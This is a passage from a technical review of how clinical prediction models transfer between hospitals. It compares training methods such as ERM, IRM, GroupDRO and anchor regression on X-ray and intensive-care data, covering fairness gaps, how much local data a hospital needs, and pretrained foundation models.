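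Training on data from more hospitals can also make a model worse. *When More is Less* (2023) compares chest X-ray models trained on one hospital's data with models trained on two, using four public datasets and nine labels. In 43% of settings, adding the second hospital lowered accuracy for the worst-off group across both hospitals, because it introduced a new spurious correlation. Balancing the data sometimes fixed this. Developers should therefore compare how common the disease is at each site before adding data from more sites.

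### Gender as the misleading signal

In the gender tests the researchers also measured fairness. Their main measure is the gap in the true positive rate. On eICU this is the share of deaths that the model flags among men minus the share it flags among women. These are the results for models selected on the training environments:

| Data and model | AUROC, gender hidden | AUROC, gender shown | Gap, gender hidden | Gap, gender shown |
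|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, ERM | 0.766 | 0.652 | 0.249 | 0.530 |
| eICU, local model | 0.886 | 0.896 | −0.179 | −0.369 |
| X-rays, ERM | 0.640 | 0.669 | 0.310 | 0.365 |
| X-rays, local model | 0.840 | 0.844 | 0.022 | 0.036 |

On eICU, including gender as an input made ERM less accurate and much less fair. ERM had learned from the training regions to associate men with death and women with survival, so it missed many of the women who died in the South. The local model had the opposite bias because it was trained on Southern data, in which women died far more often. It was by far the most accurate model here, but it still had a wide fairness gap when gender was an input.

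Zhang and colleagues write that both ERM and the other methods do worse when gender is an input, but this fits the eICU results better than the X-ray results. On the X-rays, adding gender raised ERM's AUROC slightly, by about one standard error, and slightly lowered that of most other methods. The changes were probably small because a network can infer a patient's sex from the X-ray itself. Even without gender as an input, ERM's pneumonia predictions had a correlation of 0.246 with being male, although men and women in the test data had pneumonia equally often.

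No method clearly improved both accuracy and fairness. On eICU with gender hidden, IGA did better than ERM on both measures (AUROC 0.782, gap 0.210), but each difference was about one standard error. With gender shown and models selected on the validation region, VREx and RVP had higher AUROCs than ERM (0.718 and 0.712 against 0.689) and smaller gaps (0.399 and 0.362 against 0.526). All of these differences are under two standard errors, and five runs are too few to establish such a benefit or rule it out.

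The methods were also at a disadvantage because they received the region as the environment, and their objectives don't refer to gender. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier work linking IRM to fairness used the protected groups themselves as environments. They also doubt that equal error rates are the right goal in medicine.

### Whether fairness carries over to the next hospital

A developer can target fairness directly by telling the training method which group each patient belongs to. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this on real data in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. Haoran Zhang is again an author, and Ghassemi is the last author. The team trained 3,456 networks on the Boston X-rays and tested them on five other X-ray datasets. The networks covered four labels, four ways of grouping patients (age, race, sex, and sex with race) and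 six training methods. The team measured fairness as the difference between groups in how often a network missed disease.

The corrections worked in Boston. When predicting an enlarged heart, ordinary models had a gap of about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. GroupDRO, with age groups in place of hospitals, closed this gap with a similar AUROC. So did DANN, which trains the features so that a second network cannot distinguish the groups. For the "no finding" label, however, fairer models had larger differences between groups in calibration, meaning how well predicted risks match actual rates.

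At the other sites, accuracy carried over well but fairness often did not. Yang and colleagues correlated fairness in Boston with fairness elsewhere, across models, for each of the 16 combinations of label and grouping. The correlation reached 0.98 for fluid around the lungs, grouped by age, but it was negative in five combinations and weakly positive in three others. One ordinary model, trained at Stanford to recognize X-rays without findings, wrongly cleared sick men and women about equally often there. In Boston, this error became 3.9 points more common for women and 0.8 points more common for men.

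Trafton, in *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, quotes Zhang's advice to test any outside model on local patients and, given enough data, to "train models on your own data". The 2021 study made the same recommendation, but the evidence now comes from real differences between hospitals.

Yang and colleagues suggest that developers with data from only one site choose the model whose features reveal the least about patients' demographics. Over 42 combinations of dataset, label and grouping, such models were fairer at new sites than those with the smallest fairness gap in Boston. The reported p-values, some below 10⁻⁹⁰, are too small to come from 42 cases and seem to reflect the 1,000 resamples of those cases, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values imply.

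More recent work also limits this advice. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, point out that if a model's features have the same distribution in two groups, it must flag both groups equally often, even if one has more disease. With disease rates π₀ and π₁, the error rates e₀ and e₁ then satisfy

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|

so at rates of 30% and 10%, the two error rates sum to at least 20 percentage points. On four of their five non-medical datasets, forcing the features to match widened the gap in error rates, in one case from 0.05 to 0.31. On X-rays from Stanford, where they had removed half of the women with the disease, the gap in error rates narrowed instead, from 0.10 to 0.05 for fluid in the lungs. But the difference between men and women in how often a positive result was correct doubled, from 0.08 to 0.16.

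The X-ray models retained some information about sex, which may be why the worst effects did not appear. Removing some of this information can help, as Yang and colleagues found, but removing all of it would be a mistake when the groups have different disease rates. Parikh and colleagues prefer to match features separately among patients with and without the disease. This cut the gap in error rates to 0.02 but made calibration less equal than under ERM.

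Knowing where the bias comes from may help more than a generic correction. *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (2025) deals with models that outline the heart in MRI scans. Training the model on more examples from the underrepresented group did not narrow the gap on external data, although the uncorrected model had no significant bias there. Most of the differences between ethnic groups lay outside the heart, and cropping the images to the heart improved results for both groups on the external data.

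### Why the methods gained here but not on real X-rays

Zhang and colleagues offer several explanations, and their own results allow a partial test of each.

One possible explanation for the gains is that the planted signals are simple and extreme. The planted signal is often a single variable, whereas real false signals are subtle and mixed together. The corrupted-label test supports this, since the gains shrink as the signal weakens. But a strong, simple signal is not enough for these methods to help. In the noise test, the gains were smallest at β = 2, where the signal was strongest. Gender is also a single variable when it is given to the model. By the paper's figures, gender alone would give an AUROC of about 0.90, 0.80 and 0.74 in the training regions and 0.30 in the South, yet in the South the best alternative to ERM scored 0.657 and ERM scored 0.652.

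Reversing a false signal may matter as much as its strength. *Spawrious* (2023) notes that common benchmarks of realistic images, unlike Colored MNIST, do not reverse a false signal at test time. Traces of an American hospital are probably absent from a Spanish hospital's data, rather than reversed. A model that relied on them loses accuracy but does not fall below chance, so alternative training methods have less room to improve on it.

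Another explanation is that two X-ray datasets are too few to show which features are stable. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analysed a model in which some features relate to the label in the same way in every environment, while d others vary between environments. With linear features and unlimited data, IRM finds the predictor that uses only the stable features if the number of training environments, E, is larger than d. If E ≤ d, IRM selects a predictor that uses the varying features, because a weighted combination of them has d weights and each environment adds only one equation that the weights must satisfy for the combination to look stable. When there are at least as many weights as equations, a solution always exists, and it has a lower training loss than the predictor that uses only the stable features.

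For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a predictor can look almost perfectly invariant in training but behave like ERM in any environment far enough from the training data. The same result holds for VREx and RVP. Training environments prevent this only if they roughly cover the range of possible test environments, and in that case ERM would do well too.

This explanation fits the X-ray results, because the linear result allows only one misleading feature with two training datasets, and the X-rays have at least three: the metal token, the scanner and the labelling software. It fits the corrupted-label test less well. That test adds one misleading feature and has three training regions, which should be enough unless the records already contain several other misleading features, yet IRM scored only 0.347. Selecting the model on the validation region raised the score to 0.733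 with the same three training regions, so the number of environments was not the main obstacle.

IRM also has faults of its own. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduced Colored MNIST to two bits, a stable one that is wrong 10% of the time everywhere and a misleading one that is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test environment. This is close to the corrupted-label test. These are the squared losses of the ideal predictors (lower is better):

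| Predictor | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, practical version | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Stable bit only | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The practical version of IRM only requires that multiplying the model's output by a constant cannot lower the loss in any training environment. Some predictors that use the misleading bit meet this requirement, and one of them has the lowest training loss here. Adding training environments does not help if the misleading bit is wrong less than 28% of the time in each. Sampling error is also a problem. In another example, after the error rates were shifted by at most half a percentage point, only a predictor that ignores its input met the strict form of the requirement.

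However, when Kamath and colleagues trained actual networks on images with these error rates, IRM did about as well as ERM. It also did about as well as ERM in most of the 2021 results, including those on the X-rays. IRM's faults may explain why it gained so little, but they don't explain the results for GroupDRO or CORAL.

The remaining explanation is more about the methods' reputation than their behaviour on X-rays. Their gains on Colored MNIST appeared only when models were selected using data from the test environment. This remained true when Zhang and colleagues, in their appendix, varied the share of wrong labels, the strength of the colour signal and the difference between the two training environments. With that kind of selection, some methods beat ERM even when both training environments had the same distribution. Those gains did not come from invariance, because there was no difference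 between the environments from which to learn what is stable. The researchers attributed them to early stopping and chance variation between batches of data.

Better model selection may be possible without test data. *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization* (2023) proposes a rule that uses only the training environments but also accounts for how much the features differ between them. Across 12 methods on Colored MNIST, it consistently picked better models than validation accuracy did. Holding out a training environment is not a safe substitute. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz selected models that way, ERM's average accuracy on Colored MNIST fell from 52.0% to 34.2%, because a model that does well in one of its environments can fail in another.

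The data used to select a model also have to contain enough patients from the groups of interest. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes validation data with only two examples from a minority group, so a long search can end with a model that got both right by luck.

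## Later comparisons on other patient records

In the 2021 intensive-care test, ERM's performance did not drop when it moved to the South, so the other methods had no drop to correct. In 2022 and 2023, researchers repeated the comparison on other records, including some where moving a model clearly reduces its accuracy, and again found no method that reliably beats ERM. In 2025 and 2026, researchers had a partial success with a penalty that the 2021 study did not include, and found better evidence on when a hospital benefits from outside data.

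### Four databases instead of one

Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023), in *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, combined eICU with MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III, and with databases from one Dutch and one Swiss hospital, for a total of 334,812 stays. A journal version followed in 2024. eICU alone seems to contain few hospitals that are hard to transfer models to. Spathis and Hyland searched it for such hospitals in *Looking for Out-of-Distribution Environments in Multi-center Critical Care Data* (2022) and, according to Rockenschaub and colleagues, struggled to find any.

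The models predicted death in the unit from the first 24 hours of data. Every hour, they also predicted whether acute kidney injury or sepsis would begin within the next six hours. This time, models did lose accuracy when moved to another database. The largest drop in AUROC was 0.21, for a kidney-injury model trained on the Dutch data and tested on eICU. Training on three databases at once reduced the loss but did not eliminate it. For deaths at the Swiss hospital, ERM scored 0.791 after training on the other three databases, while the local model scored 0.842.

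The team compared ERM with CORAL, VREx, MLDG, GroupDRO and Fishr, a newer method that matches the spread of the gradients across environments. Each method trained on three databases and faced the fourth as a test. These are the AUROCs for kidney injury:

| Test database | ERM | CORAL | VREx | Fishr | MLDG | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUMCdb (Netherlands) | 0.856 | 0.851 | 0.802 | 0.699 | 0.840 | 0.856 |
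| HiRID (Switzerland) | 0.683 | 0.713 | 0.754 | 0.730 | 0.682 | 0.686 |
| eICU (US) | 0.804 | 0.723 | 0.656 | 0.636 | 0.743 | 0.815 |
| MIMIC-IV (US) | 0.835 | 0.822 | 0.746 | 0.696 | 0.825 | 0.833 |

On the Swiss data, VREx closed about half of the gap between ERM and the local model, which scored 0.826. On the other three databases, it lowered the AUROC by 0.054 to 0.148. A developer who sees only the training databases has no obvious way to tell whether VREx will help or hurt at a new hospital. For sepsis, no method beat ERM by more than 0.003 on any database.

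GroupDRO was the safest alternative to ERM. It was never significantly worse, and it was significantly better in 2 of 12 comparisons. One was in predicting deaths in MIMIC-IV, where GroupDRO scored 0.848 and ERM 0.833. These two wins are weak evidence of a real advantage, because the threshold for significance was a lenient p < 0.1 and each comparison rests on five runs that share most of their training data.

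Differences in labeling may again explain part of the gap between sites. The Swiss database and eICU have little or no microbiology data, so the team identified suspected infections there from antibiotics alone. In the other two databases, it also required a culture. As with pneumonia on the X-rays, no training objective can correct for this difference.

Models trained on the pooled databases were roughly as accurate as those trained on the best single database, with some exceptions for kidney injury. This is useful because a developer rarely knows in advance which database resembles the next hospital. Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest that eICU is an extreme case of the same effect, because it includes more than 200 hospitals and almost every test hospital has a similar one in the training data. They advise developers to focus on collecting data that resemble the hospitals where the model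 will run.

Their results also show why it is useful to compare a transferred model with one trained locally. A sepsis model trained on eICU scored 0.749 on eICU and 0.769 on MIMIC-IV, so it appeared to lose no performance in the transfer, but a model trained on MIMIC-IV scored 0.824 there.

### Changes over time and between groups of patients

A hospital also changes over the years. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) treated periods of MIMIC-IV as environments. They trained models to predict death, a long stay, sepsis and the need for a ventilator, using patients from 2008 to 2016, and tested them on patients from 2017 to 2019. The methods included IRM, CORAL and GroupDRO. Some versions also used up to 1,500 unlabelled patients from the test period.

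Sepsis prediction declined most over time. An ERM model trained on data from 2008–2010 lost 0.090 of AUROC by 2017–2019. Among 100 new patients, 11 with sepsis, that meant one more missed case and seven more false alarms. Training ERM on data up to 2016 recovered as much as 0.049, depending on the outcome. The special methods did slightly better than this updated ERM in some cases and slightly worse in others. Model selection tended to choose penalties so small that they hardly affected training, and larger penalties did not help.

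Pfisterer, Harbron and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Domain Generalization for Survival Analysis in Clinical Studies*, compared four domain generalization methods with standard survival models on data from cancer patients, using only a few variables, such as age and lab results. They tested five transfers, for example from clinical trials to ordinary care, and scored the models by the C-index, roughly the share of patient pairs in which the model gives the higher risk to the patient who dies first.

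The best of the new methods beat the best standard model in two of the five comparisons. It scored 0.63 against 0.59 when the models moved between subtypes of lung cancer, and 0.66 against 0.62 when they moved between treatment groups. However, the researchers had picked the best method using its results on the target patients. When they picked it using the training data, the lead between cancer subtypes shrank to 0.01 and only the lead between treatment groups remained.

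Their most interesting result came from the lung-cancer transfer, where they removed trials from the training data so that the rest resembled the target less and less. ERM fell from 0.63 to 0.56 and the best alternative from 0.63 to 0.59. The alternatives may therefore help when new patients are very different from those in the training data, a case that most tests on real records had not examined.

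### Anchor regression on nine databases

The strongest evidence for a special training objective comes from Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*. They used data on 400,000 patients from nine intensive-care databases in the United States, Europe and China. They trained on six of the databases, holding out each in turn, and used the other three only for testing because they expected these to be the most different. Those three covered a group of hospitals around Chicago with sparser data, a Chinese children's hospital, and patients with suspected infections at a Chinese hospital.

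Anchor regression, which Rothenhäusler and colleagues proposed in 2021, starts from a concern about treatment policies. Drugs that raise blood pressure do so everywhere. Their link with death, however, depends on which patients the doctors give them to, and this differs between hospitals. If a model relies on such a link, its predictions will tend to be too high at some hospitals and too low at others. The method penalizes this directly. For a linear model with coefficients β, it solves:

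minimize over β Σₑ [ Σᵢ (yᵢᵉ − xᵢᵉβ)² + (γ − 1) · nₑ · r̄ₑ² ]

Here nₑ is the number of observations in environment e, and r̄ₑ is the mean residual there (the average of the true value minus the prediction). With γ = 1 the penalty disappears and the method is ordinary least squares. A larger γ forces the average error in each environment closer to zero.

Anchor regression differs from VREx, which penalizes unequal losses. Suppose half of the errors at one hospital are +2 and half are −2, while every error at a second hospital is +1. The first hospital has the larger squared error (4 against 1), but its errors average to zero, so anchor regression adds no penalty there. It does add a penalty for the second hospital, where the errors average +1. VREx would instead try to bring the two losses closer together.

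For linear models, the solution in theory minimizes the worst error over new environments that differ in the same directions as the training environments but more strongly. γ sets how much more strongly. Londschien and colleagues also built a version with boosted decision trees, which does not have this guarantee.

They tested both versions on four tasks, including predicting creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, 24 hours ahead. In the tree version, the penalty lowered the squared error by about 1% for four of the nine databases and by about 3% for the children's hospital. The linear version improved by 1% to 3% for three databases, again including the children's hospital. One of the four 1% gains was on MIMIC-III, which is a weak test of transfer because the training data included MIMIC-IV, from the same Boston hospital.

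To judge whether such small percentage gains matter, the researchers asked how many local patients a model would have to be trained on to match the imported one. For some databases, adding the penalty to the imported model roughly doubled that number. The children's hospital had the largest percentage gain, but fewer than 100 local patients were enough to match the imported model there, even with the penalty. A model built for adults is a poor starting point for that hospital, and a small local sample helps more than a better penalty.

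Choosing γ is the main obstacle to using the method. The right value depends on how much the new hospital differs from the training hospitals, relative to how much those differ from one another, and nobody knows this without data from the new hospital. When Londschien and colleagues chose γ by leaving out one training database at a time, they usually got a value between 1 and 4, which suits hospitals like those in the training data but is too small for the three unusual ones. Selecting for the worst database instead of the average also works poorly, because some databases are harder to predict for reasons unrelated to the shift. A developer can't just fix γ beforehand either, since in the linear models the best value fell about tenfold whenever the ordinary penalty on large coefficients rose tenfold. The gains of 1% and 3% therefore show what a well-chosen γ can achieve, and a developer may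 get less.

It is also unclear why the penalty works. Results improved on some databases even when the researchers used diagnosis codes or individual patients as the environments. They take this as a sign that the method applies more widely than its theory suggests. Alternatively, part of the benefit may have little to do with differences between hospitals. With patients as environments, for example, the penalty targets errors that persist throughout a patient's stay, and reducing those errors could help at any hospital.

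The result refines the 2021 finding without contradicting it, because Zhang and colleagues never tested anchor regression and their intensive-care test involved no large shift. Like Pfisterer and colleagues, Londschien and colleagues found gains mostly where the shift was large, and they report that the gains varied across settings. They did not run CORAL, VREx or GroupDRO on the same data, so their study cannot show whether anchor regression is better than those methods or whether larger shifts would have helped those methods too.

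### How many local patients replace outside data

In the same study, Londschien and colleagues examined when a hospital gains from outside data. They drew increasingly large samples of local patients and compared three options. Using a model trained on outside data unchanged worked best when there were very few local patients, and refitting it to the local patients worked best when there were more. With many local patients, a model trained only on them worked best, and the outside data added nothing.

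Refitting a linear model means looking for coefficients that fit the local patients without moving far from the imported ones:

minimize over β Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢβ)² + α · ‖β − β_imported‖²

A large α keeps the model close to the imported one, and the researchers chose α by cross-validation on the local data. For trees, they kept the imported splits and updated only the predictions at the ends of the branches, which requires data from fewer patients than learning new splits.

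For five of the six training databases, the imported tree model performed about as well as a model trained on 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, depending on the database and task. The outside data stopped helping once about 10,000 to 50,000 local patients were available. Some of these thresholds are extrapolated beyond the number of patients in the database.

Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, found much lower thresholds. They compared 25,062 patients from a university hospital in Dresden with MIMIC-IV and predicted death, a stay of at least seven days, and readmission. Models trained on local data generally beat those trained at the other hospital. For deaths in Dresden, adding all 55,832 MIMIC-IV training cases from Boston stopped helping once there were about 500 local cases for logistic regression,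 1,250 for a more flexible additive model and 4,250 for boosted trees.

Much of the difference is probably due to how the two teams combined the data. Bohlen and colleagues pooled the cases, so 500 Dresden patients made up less than 1% of the training data. Londschien and colleagues started with a model fitted to the outside data and adjusted it using data from local patients. They also had data from several outside hospitals instead of one. The Dresden thresholds therefore show when naive pooling stops helping, and a hospital with a few thousand patients may still gain from refitting an imported model.

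Bohlen and colleagues also looked at why models failed to transfer. Heart rate had nearly the same relation to death in both hospitals. The share of oxygen in the air a patient breathes had opposite relations to death in the two hospitals, probably because Dresden records 21%, the value for room air, for patients without a ventilator. Zhang and colleagues had to add such reversed signals artificially, but this one occurred naturally. A clinician can find the reversal by plotting what the model has learned about each variable, without any special training objective.

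Simpler models also lost less performance when moved between hospitals. When models for predicting death were moved from Boston to Dresden, logistic regression lost 6 points of AUROC on a 100-point scale and a neural network lost 10. The additive model scored highest after the move in both directions. The comparison covered only two hospitals, so this ranking may not hold elsewhere, but simpler models are easy to try before a more elaborate method.

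Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence in *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, a study of a commercial model that three Dutch hospitals use to decide when a patient can leave intensive care. The model predicts readmission or death within seven days. At the academic hospital in Amsterdam, a model trained on its own data had an AUROC of 0.765, compared with 0.711 for one trained on data from the other two hospitals. Pooling the data from those two, which had about 10,000 and 19,000 patients, barely changed the AUROC at either.

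Much of the gap in Amsterdam came from heart surgery patients. Among the other patients, the local model led by only 0.681 to 0.666. For the heart surgery patients, the pooled model predicted an average risk of 6.8%, when the true rate was 2.2%. Such an error does not affect AUROC if the patients are still ranked in the right order, but a doctor who relies on the percentage might keep patients in intensive care unnecessarily. Dam and colleagues conclude that an imported model needs careful recalibration, and that the correction may need to differ between groups of patients.

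These studies support the 2021 advice to consider a local model, at least for hospitals with many thousands of patients. They also remove one doubt about the X-ray results, because death, unlike a radiologist's label, means the same thing at every hospital. But a local model can still depend on local recording habits, and sepsis prediction got worse over time, which shows that a local model will need updating when practice changes.

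### Pretraining on large collections of records

A different approach is to pretrain a model on a large collection of records before it learns any specific task. Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023), in *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, did this with the records of up to 1.8 million Stanford patients. They trained a model to predict the next day's medical codes from a patient's history, then froze it and trained a logistic regression on its summary of each patient.

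They compared this with a logistic regression on ordinary counts of codes, training both on admissions from 2009 to 2012. For transfers to intensive care, the pretrained version had lost 3.3% of its AUROC by 2017–2021, while the count-based one had lost 8.0%. For readmission within 30 days, the pretrained version lost more, 7.3% against 4.4%. The study covers change over time within one health system, so it cannot show that such a model transfers to a new hospital.

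Burger, Chopard and colleagues (2026) tested that directly in *A Foundation Model for Intensive Care*. They trained a model, ICareFM, on 650,000 intensive-care stays from the United States, Europe and China. They report that in their own tests it consistently beat conventional models and other recent pretrained models, including at hospitals outside its training data. Londschien and colleagues, some of whom also worked on ICareFM, write that its performance at a new hospital matched that of a model trained on several thousand local patients. They found similar results for their own much simpler tree models, so pretraining has not made local data unnecessary.

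Londschien and colleagues also cite the 2025 version of the ICareFM paper, which gives a rule of thumb that quadrupling the outside data helps about as much as doubling the local data. By that rule, it would take a hundred times as much outside data to match the gain from ten times as many local patients.

*Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2025) describes a pretrained model that the researchers fine-tuned to predict deaths in a database not used in pretraining. It beat models trained from scratch, particularly when there were fewer than 5,000 training examples, so smaller hospitals are likely to benefit most from pretraining.

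Data from labelled patients remain valuable even for very large models. *Training and Scaling Compute-Optimal Physiological Waveform Foundation Models* (October 2026) covers models that process continuous signals from patients. In a model with 2.1 billion parameters, about thirteen times as much pretraining data reduced the average ranking error on eight clinical tasks by 3.3% to 4.3%. Increasing the number of labelled patients tenfold, from 408 to 4,071, reduced it by 7.6% to 8.2%.
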